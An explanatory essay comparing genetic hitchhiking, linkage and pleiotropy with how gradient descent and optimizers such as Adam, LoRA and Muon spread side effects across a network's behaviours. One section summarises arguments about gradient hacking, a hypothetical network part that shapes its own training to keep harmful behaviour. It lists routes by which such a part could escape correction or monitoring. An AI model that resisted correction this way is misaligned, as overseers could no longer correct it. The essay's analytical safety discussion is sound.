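In a network with 7,489 equally important parameters, a typical accepted mutation changes about 3,700 of them in the harmful direction. It is accepted because the helpful changes outnumber the harmful ones by about 55 on average. A small enough gradient step changes all 7,489 parameters in the helpful direction.

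Selection can separate the effects of individual parameters or alleles through repetition. In the experiment by Whitelam and colleagues, each parameter's average movement over many runs followed its own effect on the loss. Recombination does something similar in a sexual population by putting an allele into many different genomes, so that in the long run the allele's success depends more on its own effect and less on its neighbours. In this respect gradient descent resembles selection with very free recombination, where hitchhiking is weakest.

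Gradient descent assigns credit separately to each parameter but not to each behaviour, so training on replies about grief can still alter replies about drug dosages. It therefore allows little hitchhiking of the kind that b represents, but many side effects through shared parameters.

### Neutral parameters in practice

In plain gradient descent b doesn't move, but real training departs from the plain version.

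Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is one ten-thousandth, an unused b that starts at 1 falls to about 0.37 in 10,000 steps. Here b shrinks steadily even though it has no effect on the loss. This isn't hitchhiking, because b would shrink just as fast if a were not improving.

Batch noise is a harder case because it can move b even when the average gradient for b is zero. That average may be zero because half of the training examples favour a higher b and half a lower one. Few batches have an even split, so b moves a little at most steps. If the examples that favour a higher b also tend to favour a higher a, the two parameters' random movements will be correlated, as in the critic's example. This association resembles linkage disequilibrium, except that it is in the training data rather than in a population of genomes.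 But b still moves because of its own effect on the examples in the batch. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss on any example gets no batch noise.

Noise can also move a network after it has fitted its training data. Large networks often have more parameters than they need, so many different settings give a loss of zero. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2026) studies how noisy gradient descent slowly moves along this set of settings. Researchers have in some cases linked this movement to better performance on new data. A parameter can therefore move even in a direction where the loss is flat. But this movement can continue after the loss has stopped improving, so b is not being carried along by an improvement in a.

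Some parameters have no effect at first but matter later. Suppose a network's output is a + b × c, and c starts at zero. Changing b does nothing, so its gradient is zero. Once training moves c, b begins to matter, and its sign determines whether c should go up or down. Under gradient descent, b still has its starting value when c first moves. Under mutation and selection, b may have drifted past zero by then, which would send c the opposite way, so passenger noise can have lasting consequences. Gradient descent also depends on chance here, because developers usually choose the starting values at random, but this happens before training begins.

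A parameter can also be neutral for the training task and important for something else. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in succession: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. They did this once with GRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning, and once with evolution strategies. At each step, the evolution strategy scored 30 randomly altered copies of the model, then moved the model by an average of the alterations, weighted by score. It too gave each set of alterations one score, though it did not keep or reject single mutants.

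Both methods learned the tasks about equally well, but the evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far, depending on the stage of training. Hoy and colleagues derive a formula for how far the parameters would move if the scores carried no information and the parameters followed a pure random walk. For the 400 steps of this training, the formula gives a distance of 174. The measured distance was 173, so nearly all of the movement was noise.

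The noise did not hurt the trained tasks much, but it probably hurt others. On a test of general knowledge, the model's score fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 per cent under GRPO. The loss of 3.7 points is about 520 of the test's 14,042 questions, too many to dismiss as chance variation among questions, although the experiment used only one model and one random seed. But on a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points under GRPO, a loss of only about seven of the test's 541 prompts.

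Large mutations can even produce a trend indirectly. Grimmer describes simulations in which high mutation rates favoured genomes that tolerated mutations well over those with the highest fitness, an effect known as "survival of the flattest". Kucharavy and colleagues suspect that flat regions of a network's loss surface reflect the same kind of robustness. In their tests, networks in flatter regions did better on corrupted images but no better on digits missing from their training data. Where such a trend exists, it favours settings that tolerate random changes in general, rather than any particular passenger.

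### Room for useless and harmful parts

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical danger in which part of a network influences its own training so that some harmful behaviour persists. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that gradient descent would dismantle such a part because it assigns credit to each parameter. If the part raises the loss, each step adjusts its internal parameters and its incoming and outgoing connections in the direction that reduces the loss.

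A genetic algorithm only has to find some change that lowers the loss. It can keep a harmful part, or make it worse, as long as an improvement elsewhere outweighs the damage. Conjecture calls this tolerance for harmful parts "slack", and expects gradient hackers to appear much more readily in networks trained by genetic algorithms than in those trained by gradient descent.

The two-parameter example shows how much slack there is. Suppose that raising a lowers the loss, and that raising b by the same amount now increases it by some fraction of that reduction. The table compares 400 accepted mutations of size 0.01 with gradient descent over the same average distance.

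| Harm from b, as a fraction of the benefit from a | Change in b under gradient descent | Average change in b under mutation and selection | Runs of mutation and selection in which b ends higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 44% |
| 0.1 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 6% |

Conjecture is right about the difference. When the harm is a tenth of the benefit, mutation and selection still leave b worse than it began in about one run in 18, while gradient descent never does. But the averages are the same, and the middle row shows that where the loss is nearly flat, gradient descent moves b in the right direction so slowly that most of the harm remains at the end.

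Conjecture acknowledges this, and says that a gradient hacker in a very flat region could last for an entire training run, though optimizers that rescale gradients would reduce the problem. The essay also says that developers often cap the size of each update, which would slow the removal of a part with very large weights. A part that raised the loss on some examples and lowered it on others might also escape correction, because the effects could cancel out when averaged over a batch. Conjecture thinks developers could detect most such cases by monitoring training, but that cancellation within batches would be hard to see.

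The evidence for the argument is mostly theoretical. Its author tried to build small gradient hackers by hand and failed, but warns that the failure may reflect a lack of ingenuity. The argument covers only training on a fixed supply of data. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs affect what it is trained on next, which gives a harmful part of the model another way to persist.

Without weight decay, gradient descent leaves a part of a network unchanged if that part never affects the loss. Mutation and selection would keep making random changes to it, and in time those changes would probably destroy whatever it did.

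## Pleiotropy and how it is told apart from linkage

Gradient descent leaves little room for hitchhiking, but it changes parameters that many behaviours share. The closest idea in genetics is pleiotropy, in which one gene influences two or more traits. For example, the mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, a lung disease, also make men infertile (Zhang, 2023, *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*).

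### What counts as one gene and one trait

*The many faces of pleiotropy* (Paaby and Rockman, 2013) argues that how common pleiotropy is depends on how it is defined. Biologists use the term when a gene has several molecular functions, when a mutation changes several features of an organism, and when a mutation affects several components of fitness, such as survival and fertility. These need not occur together. A mutation in a gene with two functions may damage only one of them and change a single trait. Conversely, a mutation that only changes the amount of one transport protein on a yeast cell may help the cell in one environment and harm it in another. That mutation is pleiotropic only if growth in each environment counts as a separate trait.

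Traits are also hard to count. A tree's height and twice its height are one trait, but Zhang points out that people would disagree about whether the lengths of the left and right arms, or of an arm and a leg, are one trait or two. Researchers usually count every trait they measured separately unless two are perfectly correlated. A study that takes more measurements of the skull will therefore find more pleiotropy in genes that affect the skull.

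Selection can only change the frequencies of the alleles a population contains, so correlated responses depend more on how a gene's alleles differ than on how many traits the gene affects. A gene that affects ten traits causes no correlated response if its alleles differ only in their effect on one of those traits.

### Independent, mediated and apparent pleiotropy

Mutations that shorten the protein αB-crystallin are associated with both cataracts and heart muscle disease. The eye and the heart both make this protein, but it seems to have unrelated functions in each. The cataract does not harm the heart, so the gene affects the two traits independently.

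In mediated pleiotropy, the gene changes one trait and that trait changes the other. For example, the sickle-cell mutation makes haemoglobin molecules join into chains when they are not carrying oxygen. The chains bend red blood cells into a sickle shape, the bent cells get stuck in small blood vessels, and organs lose part of their blood supply.

To tell mediated from independent pleiotropy, researchers can hold the first trait constant and see whether the second still changes. Zhang uses the example of a mutation that raises the risk of high blood pressure and shortens life. Suppose carriers die four years early on average. If the gap disappears among people with similar blood pressure, the effect on lifespan is mediated. If it stays at four years, the effects are independent, and if it shrinks to one year, the mutation acts in both ways. A blood pressure drug would help only with the mediated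 part. The comparison can mislead if something else, such as diet, affects both blood pressure and lifespan. Zhang says separating the two kinds is still difficult in general.

Apparent pleiotropy comes from linkage, the tendency of neighbouring genes to pass to offspring together. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* describes a chicken cross in which several domestication traits at first seemed to come from the same regions of the genome. After further generations of crossing, researchers found that these regions contained separate genes close together. The Dalmatian's spots and high uric acid are probably another case of linkage.

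### Crossing, mapping and editing

Recombination gradually removes associations that are due to linkage, but it leaves those due to pleiotropy, because it cannot separate an allele from itself. If two sites have a recombination fraction c, and the population mates at random without selection, linkage disequilibrium shrinks to (1 − c)^t of its original value after t generations:

| Cause of the association | Share left after 9 generations | Share left after 100 generations |
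|---|---|---|
| Genes on different chromosomes (c = 0.5) | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| Linked genes, c = 0.1 | 39% | 0.003% |
| Linked genes, c = 0.01 | 91% | 37% |
| Linked genes, c = 0.001 | 99% | 90% |
| One pleiotropic gene | 100% | 100% |

Jeffrey Conner applied this test to wild radishes, in which six measurements of the flower are correlated. *Evolution of floral morphology* reports that the correlations hardly changed after the researchers pollinated two populations of 300 plants by hand, mating them at random for nine generations. It describes this as strong evidence of pleiotropy. The table supports ruling out linkage between distant genes as the cause, but nine generations are too few to rule out linkage between very close ones.

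A similar test on white campion, a wildflower, had a different result. Earlier evidence suggested that pleiotropy caused the correlation between male and female flower size. But *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria* reports that when researchers selected plants to break this correlation, it almost vanished in one line within a few generations.

In a simulation, researchers can apply the rule directly. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* shuffled the alleles among 1,000 simulated individuals, which removed all linkage disequilibrium at once, and attributed any remaining association to pleiotropy.

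The rule has exceptions. Paaby and Rockman note that some linked genes, such as those on the Y chromosome, may never recombine, while other genes can alter or cancel one effect of a pleiotropic allele. They conclude that the distinction between linkage and pleiotropy does not always matter for evolution. Pleiotropy also does not always prevent two traits from diverging. The lengths of two parts of the radish flower have a genetic correlation of about 0.85, which researchers attribute to pleiotropy. When they selected for a greater difference between the two lengths, the difference grew by six standard deviations in nine generations in one population.

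Fine mapping tries to locate the genes themselves. Researchers compare DNA markers with traits in many individuals to find regions where particular markers are associated with particular trait values. If two traits map to the same region, it may contain one pleiotropic gene or several linked ones. More markers and more generations of recombination can narrow the region. *Detection of multiple quantitative trait loci and their pleiotropic effects*, a study of pigs, warns that failing to find two genes does not prove there is only one, because the test may be too weak.

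The most direct test is to alter only one gene and measure the traits. Any consistent difference must come from that gene. This is also the only one of the three tests that works on a single neural network, where researchers can change one component and measure several behaviours.

Even this test can fail to show what a natural allele does, because geneticists often disable the whole gene. That removes all the gene's functions, whereas a natural allele may change only one. To attribute a correlated response to pleiotropy, they would have to insert the natural allele and show that it changes both traits.

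### How many traits a gene affects

On the universal view of pleiotropy, every mutation affects every trait, if only slightly. All the genes in a cell share the raw materials and machinery for making proteins, so a change in one gene's activity should affect all the others somewhat. On the modular view, a typical mutation affects only a few traits, which mostly belong to the same functional group.

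In 2011, Zhang and Günter Wagner argued that pleiotropy is limited. Zhang has collected counts from both knockout studies, which disable or suppress genes one at a time, and mapping studies.

| Study | Traits measured | Median number affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast knockouts, cell shape | 279 | 7 |
| Yeast knockouts, growth in different environments | 22 | 2 |
| Nematode knockouts, early embryo | 44 | 4 |
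| Mouse knockouts, body and physiology | 308 | 6 |
| Mouse mapping, skeleton | 70 | 6 |
| Stickleback mapping, body shape | 54 | 1 |
| Human mapping, diseases and other traits | 558 | 5 |

In each study, a few genes affect many traits. The two most pleiotropic human genes are each associated with 123 of the 558 traits. The links between genes and traits also cluster far more strongly than in random networks with the same number of links, as the modular view predicts.

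Paaby and Rockman object that the yeast counts leave out 1,105 genes whose deletion kills the cell. The study of cell shape measured 4,718 others. A dead cell differs from a living one in every trait, so by this count nearly a fifth of the genes have the greatest possible pleiotropy. The growth study also did not count the effect of a deletion that slowed growth equally in every environment. Two teams counted the defects in the same nematode data differently. One found an average of 4.6 per gene and called pleiotropy low, while the other found seven and called it extensive.

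Small effects are a more serious problem, because a gene can affect a trait too weakly to detect but strongly enough for selection to act on it. Suppose a 1 per cent change in a trait changes fitness by 0.1 per cent, in a species with an effective population size of a million. By the rule of thumb for drift, selection can act on fitness differences as small as about one in a million. That corresponds to a 0.001 per cent change in the trait, and Zhang says almost no measurement is that precise.

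Zhang nevertheless rejects universal pleiotropy as a scientific hypothesis, because its defenders can always attribute a missing effect to weak measurements. Paaby and Rockman agree that nobody can test the strongest version, which may be true and still have no practical importance. They think researchers could test a weaker version by measuring the distribution of effect sizes. In this version, a mutation can affect any trait, but many effects are small or zero.

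The evidence is compatible with many tiny effects and a few large, clustered ones. Of 3,268 mouse knockouts in *Genic constraint against nonsynonymous variation across the mouse genome*, 69 per cent changed more than one measurement and 11 per cent changed none, but most genes affected only a small share of the traits. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* describes the dispute as really about whether small effects matter. That seems right, and the same question applies to the parameters of a neural network.

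### Antagonistic pleiotropy

An allele has antagonistic pleiotropy if it improves one trait and worsens another, usually judged by how each trait affects fitness. Such an allele can spread despite the harm it does. For example, the sickle-cell allele can cause sickle-cell disease but also protects against malaria.

The best-known application of pleiotropy is George Williams's 1957 theory of ageing. Suppose people have 2.00 children on average before the age of 40 and 0.05 afterwards. An allele that raises the number before 40 to 2.10 but kills its carriers at 40 would still spread, because they would have 2.10 children instead of 2.05. In flies and worms, mutations that lengthen life often reduce reproduction or resistance to stress, as the theory predicts. In people, genetic variants associated with more reproduction tend to be associated with shorter lives. But Zhang notes that the two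 associations may come from the same variants or from linked ones, so this evidence does not establish pleiotropy.

Antagonistic effects can also appear when the environment changes. Chen and Zhang grew yeast in five media in turn, for 224 generations each. Some alleles quickly became more common in one medium and then much rarer in the next.

Gene duplication sometimes removes the conflict. In an ancestor of a leaf-eating monkey, the gene for an enzyme that digests two forms of RNA was duplicated. One copy kept its activity against double-stranded RNA, which probably helps to fight viruses. The other acquired nine changes and became better at digesting single-stranded RNA from food, but each change weakened its action against double-stranded RNA. With only one copy of the gene, the monkeys would have lost a defence as their digestion improved.

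### Belyaev's foxes

For decades, Belyaev's foxes seemed the best evidence that selection for one trait could change many others. Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms and bred from the animals that reacted least fearfully to a hand in their cage.

Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, proposed that the changes that accompany tameness came from the neural crest. This is a group of cells in the early embryo that spread through the body and form pigment cells, parts of the face and the part of the adrenal glands that produces adrenaline. Alleles that reduced the number or movement of these cells might make an animal calmer and also give it white patches, a shorter face and floppy ears. Tameness and white patches would then both result from the same shortage of cells, rather than tameness causing the patches.

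*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the experiment's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start an industry in Russia. Researchers had analysed mitochondrial DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes, and all 24 carried Canadian variants. The Canadian breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, and some of their adult foxes had floppy ears. A 1922 photograph shows a farm fox resting in a man's arms.

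Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to a domestication syndrome only if it appears or spreads rapidly when selection for tameness begins, is significantly more common in the selected animals, and is more frequent in the tamer ones. They found that no trait in the foxes met all three conditions. White markings occurred in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 and 1 per cent. Ears stayed floppy beyond three weeks of age in only 0.23 per cent of the selected foxes and 0.17 per cent of the unselected ones.

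The Canadian history undermines the claim that selection for tameness created these traits, but it does not by itself rule out a correlated response, because selection can make an old allele more common. Pleiotropy is only one possible explanation for the difference in white markings. An allele for white markings could have been close to one for tameness on the same chromosome, or could have become common by chance in a small population. Belyaev's team might also have unintentionally favoured white-marked foxes, since they expected tame animals to have such markings. Lord and colleagues found no report that the white-marked foxes were tamer than the others. In rats bred for tameness, white spotting and tameness were not inherited together.

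The change in breeding season looks more like mediated pleiotropy. Stress suppresses reproduction in captive animals, so calmer foxes might breed earlier because they are calmer. An early report from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier, and that a fox that became more fearful with age no longer did so. Since the fox's genome had not changed, this suggests that fear itself affected breeding.

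Several biologists disputed the broader conclusion. *Straw Foxes* (Zeder, 2020) criticised the evaluation, and *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (Wright, Henriksen and Johnsson, 2020) called the criteria too restrictive because they excluded features that most domestic animals share. *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and Karlsson, 2020) replied that the evidence for such features was weak. For example, one study of brain size had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which are descended from early domestic horses.

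Wright, Henriksen and Johnsson accept a small core of shared traits but reject the neural crest explanation. In *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, they point out that the genes offered as evidence for it help build many parts of the body. They write that calling them neural crest genes is like calling everything French "Paris-associated".

Later work has not settled the matter. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that the skulls of wild foxes differed more from those of either farmed group than the two farmed groups' skulls differed from each other. This supports Lord and colleagues, though the samples were small. *The domestication of the larynx* still treats the fox and rat experiments as strong evidence that selection for tameness changes other traits. Even if such selection does change other traits, nobody has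 identified an allele that makes a fox both tamer and white-marked, so the fox experiment is weak evidence for pleiotropy.

### Spandrels

A trait can also be a by-product of how a body is built. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called such traits spandrels, after the tapering triangular spaces left between the arches whenever a dome is set on four round arches. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fit these spaces so well that the building might seem to have been designed around them. Gould and Lewontin used the example to warn biologists against assuming that every trait exists because selection favoured it.

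Gould later gave the example of snails. A shell that grows as a tube winding around an axis often has a hollow along that axis, and some species keep their eggs there. The geometry of the coil produces the hollow whether or not the snail uses it.

Geneticists detect pleiotropy by comparing individuals with different alleles, because it concerns the effects of genetic differences. A spandrel, such as the hollow in a snail's shell, can exist without any such differences. If every snail in a population had the same genome, every shell would still have its hollow, and recombination would not remove it. An allele that loosens the coil is pleiotropic because it both changes the outside of the shell and widens the hollow, but the hollow exists in the first place because of the geometry of coiling.

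## The equation for correlated change in genetics and in training

Pleiotropy and linkage can produce the same correlated response. Geneticists predict its size in either case with an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979. A small training step follows an equation of the same form, in which one part could represent pleiotropy and another linkage.

### Lande's equation

The derivation starts from the rule for a type's share in the next generation, p′ = p × w / w̄. As Fruit of Preterition's *Natural Selection* explains, if offspring inherit a trait value z unchanged, the population's average, z̄, changes by

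Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if fitter individuals tend to have higher values of the trait. Suppose half of a population of asexual insects are 10 millimetres long and leave an average of 1.8 descendants, while the other half are 12 millimetres long and leave an average of 2.2. The covariance is 0.2 and the average fitness is 2, so the average length rises by 0.1 millimetres in the next generation.

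Most traits are only partly heritable, so the formula needs the covariance between fitness and the heritable part of the trait. Suppose also that relative fitness, w/w̄, rises by β₁ for each unit of trait 1 and by β₂ for each unit of trait 2. Substituting this into the covariance gives

Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

or Δz̄ = Gβ for short. This is Lande's equation. The list β is the selection gradient, which measures how strongly selection favours a higher value of each trait when the others stay the same. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines it as the derivative of the logarithm of average fitness with respect to the average trait, which comes to the same thing if the traits follow a bell curve.

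The table G is the G-matrix. G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the heritable variances of the two traits, and G₁₂ and G₂₁, which are equal, are the heritable covariance between them. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of Brassica rapa plants, uses the equation to divide each trait's response into a direct part, due to selection on the trait itself, and an indirect part, due to selection on the other traits. The indirect part can be larger. For example, if both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5, and selection favours trait 1 with a strength of 1 but opposes trait 2 with a strength of 0.3, then trait 2 has an indirect response of 0.5 and a direct response of −0.3, so it rises by 0.2.

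The equation is an idealization. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, it assumes an infinite sexual population and traits that depend on very many genes of tiny effect. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, notes that the single-trait version relies on the parents' genetic values following a bell curve, which cannot be observed directly. Predictions sometimes fail, and Steinar Engen and Bernt-Erik Sæther, in work described by the American Society of Naturalists, suggest that some failures occur because models leave out mutation, drift and changes in the environment.

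### The equation for a training step

In training, the counterpart of a trait is the network's output for a particular input. Let f(x) be the output for a training input x, and let r be the loss gradient with respect to that output, meaning the amount by which the loss would rise if f(x) rose by one unit. Let ∇f(x) be the list of how much f(x) would change with each parameter. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of the loss is r × ∇f(x), so a step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

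θ′ − θ = −η × r × ∇f(x)

For a second input q, a small change in the parameters changes the output by approximately ∇f(q) · (θ′ − θ), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Combining the two formulas gives

change in f(q) ≈ −η × K(q, x) × r, where K(q, x) = ∇f(q) · ∇f(x)

K is the tangent kernel. It is large if the two outputs depend strongly on the same parameters in the same direction, negative if they depend on them in opposite directions, and zero if a small step on x leaves the output for q unchanged. With several inputs and outputs, K becomes a table, like G, and r becomes a list, like β.

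We can test the formula on the one-parameter network described earlier, which multiplies its input by θ. Its output for an input of 3 changes by 3 for each unit of θ, and its output for an input of 1 changes by 1, so K(3, 1) = 3 × 1 = 3. With the loss gradient of −2 and learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts a change of −0.1 × 3 × (−2) = 0.6. The output for an input of 3 rose by this amount, from 3 to 3.6.

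| In Lande's equation | In a training step |
|---|---|
| Average traits, z̄ | Outputs for particular inputs, f |
| Selection gradient, β (uphill in fitness) | Loss gradient, −r (downhill in loss) |
| G-matrix, G | Tangent kernel, K |
| One generation | One step of size η |

### Pleiotropy and linkage in the G-matrix

According to *Developmental lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation*, the covariances in G can come from pleiotropy or from linkage. If genes have additive effects, a product of three tables separates the two:

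G = J Σ Jᵀ

J lists how much each trait changes when each gene changes, and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Σ (sigma) lists the variances and covariances of the gene variants in the population. Pleiotropy is a property of J, because it concerns the effects of a gene, while linkage disequilibrium is a property of Σ. In bacteria with one copy of each gene, the entry of Σ for two alleles is D from the hitchhiking example.

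Suppose a population has two genes, with values a and b, and selection pushes trait 1 with a strength of 1 and ignores trait 2. In the first case, gene b affects both traits:

trait 1 = a + 0.5b, trait 2 = b

The genes vary independently, each with a variance of 1, so Σ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Selection on trait 1 favours gene a with strength 1 and gene b with strength 0.5, so a rises by 1 and b by 0.5. Trait 1 rises by 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and trait 2 by 0.5.

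In the second case, each gene affects only its own trait, so trait 1 = a and trait 2 = b, but a and b have a covariance of 0.4. Selection favours only a and raises trait 1 by 1. Trait 2 also rises, by 0.4, because high values of b tend to occur in the same genomes as high values of a.

In both cases trait 2 changes by 40 per cent as much as trait 1, but only the first case is pleiotropy. Someone who measured only the traits could not distinguish the cases by this ratio, or even by a complete G-matrix, because separate genes with variances of 1.25 and 1 and a covariance of 0.5 would give the same G-matrix as the pleiotropic gene. Recombination would gradually remove the correlated response in the second case but not in the first.

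*Fruit of Preterition* replaces Σ in the product with M, a table of the covariances of new mutations. If mutations are equally common and independent, M is proportional to the identity, and J M Jᵀ has the same form as the tangent kernel. But using M instead of Σ leaves out most linkage, because new mutations at different sites can be independent even when existing alleles are strongly associated, as they were in the yeast populations.

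In plain gradient descent the kernel is J Jᵀ, where J now lists how each output depends on each parameter. The identity matrix replaces Σ, which removes the part of the equation that could represent linkage and leaves only the part that corresponds to pleiotropy. In the second case, b would have a gradient of zero and would not change.

The identity doesn't measure variation, though. A run with one network has no variation among genomes, so its real covariance table would be all zeros, and Lande's equation would predict no change. Training still changes the network, because the gradient is calculated from the parameters' effects and doesn't depend on having variants.

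### A G-matrix for behaviours

A 2026 *Fruit of Preterition* post on evolution and deep learning proposed measuring a G-matrix for a language model's behaviours. Researchers would choose several behaviours, such as writing code, talking like a pirate and acting as developers intend, and score each one with its own loss. They would then calculate the gradient of each loss and multiply the gradients in pairs. The result for each pair predicts how much training on one behaviour would change the other. The post gives no measurements.

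An invented network with two parameters shows how such a table would work. Suppose the gradient of the coding loss is (2, 1), the gradient of the pirate loss is (0, 1), and the gradient of the alignment loss is (−1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on each behaviour changes the losses as follows:

| Behaviour trained | Coding loss | Pirate loss | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
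| Talking like a pirate | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Alignment | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Training on code makes alignment slightly worse here, and training on alignment makes coding worse by the same amount. The table is always symmetric under plain gradient descent, as a G-matrix is. Researchers could test the proposal by training on each behaviour separately and comparing the two side effects.

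The post also points out that most of the variation in measured G-matrices is usually in a few directions, and compares this with the finding that developers can fine-tune large models by adjusting relatively few numbers. The resemblance is suggestive, but many other systems with correlated parts also vary mainly in a few directions.

The post describes the similarity between the equations as weak evidence for a deeper resemblance between evolution and training, and puts more weight on surprising phenomena that the two share. It also warns that similar equations need not produce similar dynamics. This warning applies to the table of behaviours, which describes a single small step. Predicting a whole training run would require knowing how the table changes as training proceeds.

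### What optimizers change

Few developers train language models with plain gradient descent. Most optimizers precondition the gradient, multiplying it by another table, P, before taking the step. The change in outputs then depends on J P Jᵀ, so P takes the place of Σ. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) gives Lande's equation a similar interpretation, as movement up a fitness gradient in a space where the covariance table determines distances.

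Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that, early in training, this moves every parameter by about the same distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Small gradients therefore have as much effect as large ones.

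In the pleiotropic case, pushing trait 1 up gives *a* twice the gradient of *b*, but Adam would move them equally in its early steps. If both rise by 1, trait 1 rises by 1.5 and trait 2 by 1. The side effect is then 67 per cent of the intended change, instead of 40 per cent under plain gradient descent. In the case with separate genes, the gradient for *b* is zero, so neither Adam nor plain gradient descent changes it. Adam can therefore strengthen or weaken side effects through shared parameters, but it doesn't add anything like linkage between separate parameters.

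Adam also makes the table of behaviours asymmetric. In the invented network, an early Adam step on coding would move both parameters by the same amount, and their effects on alignment would cancel out, but a step on alignment would still raise the coding loss by 0.01. Malladi and colleagues accordingly use an asymmetric kernel for early Adam. They also cite Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel describes Adam in general, for example late in training with large batches.

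Some training methods do mix the gradients of different parameters. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one that starts random and one that starts at zero. The first step then changes the weights by the gradient multiplied by a random matrix whose off-diagonal entries aren't zero. If the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, those entries are typically about a quarter as large as the diagonal ones. A weight with a gradient of zero can therefore be moved by the gradients of other weights in its column.

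This is closer to linkage than anything in plain gradient descent, but it probably has little effect on a model's overall behaviour. The off-diagonal entries are as likely to be negative as positive, so their effects on the outputs largely cancel. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA with wide enough matrices leaves the tangent kernel nearly unchanged, at least when plain gradient descent with the full matrices would stay close to a fixed kernel.

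Muon, an optimizer that some developers use for large models, mixes gradients more systematically. In its idealized form, it replaces the gradient of a square weight matrix with the nearest matrix whose rows are at right angles and have length 1. If the gradients of a two-by-two matrix are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the result is about 0.45, 0.89, 0.89 and −0.45. The fourth weight moves even though it has no effect on the loss. But with both LoRA and Muon, the association comes from the training method rather than common ancestry, and no rival version of the weight disappears.

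The division between J and Σ is also more arbitrary in a network than in a genome. Suppose a developer rewrites the pleiotropic case with a new parameter c, where b = 2c. Trait 1 is now a + c and trait 2 is 2c, which allows the same combinations of traits as before. But a step of plain gradient descent on trait 1 now raises both traits by 2, so the side effect has grown from 40 to 100 per cent of the intended change. With other substitutions, a developer could turn associations in P into shared effects in J. Breeders can't do this, because recombination separates physical pieces of DNA, whatever units geneticists use to describe them.

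### A lower bound on side effects

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (2026), Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, even a large network with many parameters can't learn a few new answers and leave everything else unchanged.

They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on a set of evaluation inputs, which can be any inputs whose answers fine-tuning was not meant to change. The first step of fine-tuning can change the parameters only by a linear combination of the gradients of the fine-tuning outputs. These combinations form the fine-tuning tangent space. With 10 examples and one output each, the space has at most 10 dimensions, even if the model has billions of parameters.

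Some directions in this space affect the evaluation outputs more than others. For each direction, Awasthi and colleagues consider how much the evaluation outputs change, as a root mean square, when the parameters move one unit of distance. The tangent-space overlap is the smallest of these values. If it is greater than zero, every direction available to fine-tuning also changes the evaluation outputs. The theorem then gives

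spillover ≥ C × (overlap × initial error ÷ maximum sensitivity)²

C is a positive constant. The initial error is the magnitude of the vector of differences between the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples and the desired outputs. The maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the model's outputs on those examples that one unit of movement can cause.

The theorem covers gradient descent with a squared-error loss and small steps, run until the model fits every fine-tuning example. It assumes that no example's gradient is a linear combination of the others, or close to one. The initial error must also be small, and smaller still if the gradients change quickly near the starting parameters. Under these conditions, the parameters stay close to their starting values and move almost entirely within the original tangent space. Researchers call this lazy training.

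The proof is short for a model whose outputs depend linearly on its parameters. To correct the initial error, the parameters must move a distance of at least that error divided by the maximum sensitivity. Gradient descent keeps this movement in the tangent space, and each unit of movement there changes the evaluation outputs by at least the overlap. Multiplying the minimum distance by the overlap gives the bound. Most of the general proof shows that the curvature of a nonlinear model is too slight to cancel the effect.

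The pleiotropic case can illustrate training if trait 1 is the output that fine-tuning should raise by 1 and trait 2 is an evaluation output. The gradient of trait 1 with respect to a and b is (1, 0.5), so gradient descent raises a by 0.8 and b by 0.4. This increases trait 1 by 1 and trait 2 by 0.4. The equation gives the same change in trait 2. The overlap is 0.447 and the maximum sensitivity of trait 1 is 1.118, and 0.447 × 1 ÷ 1.118 = 0.4.

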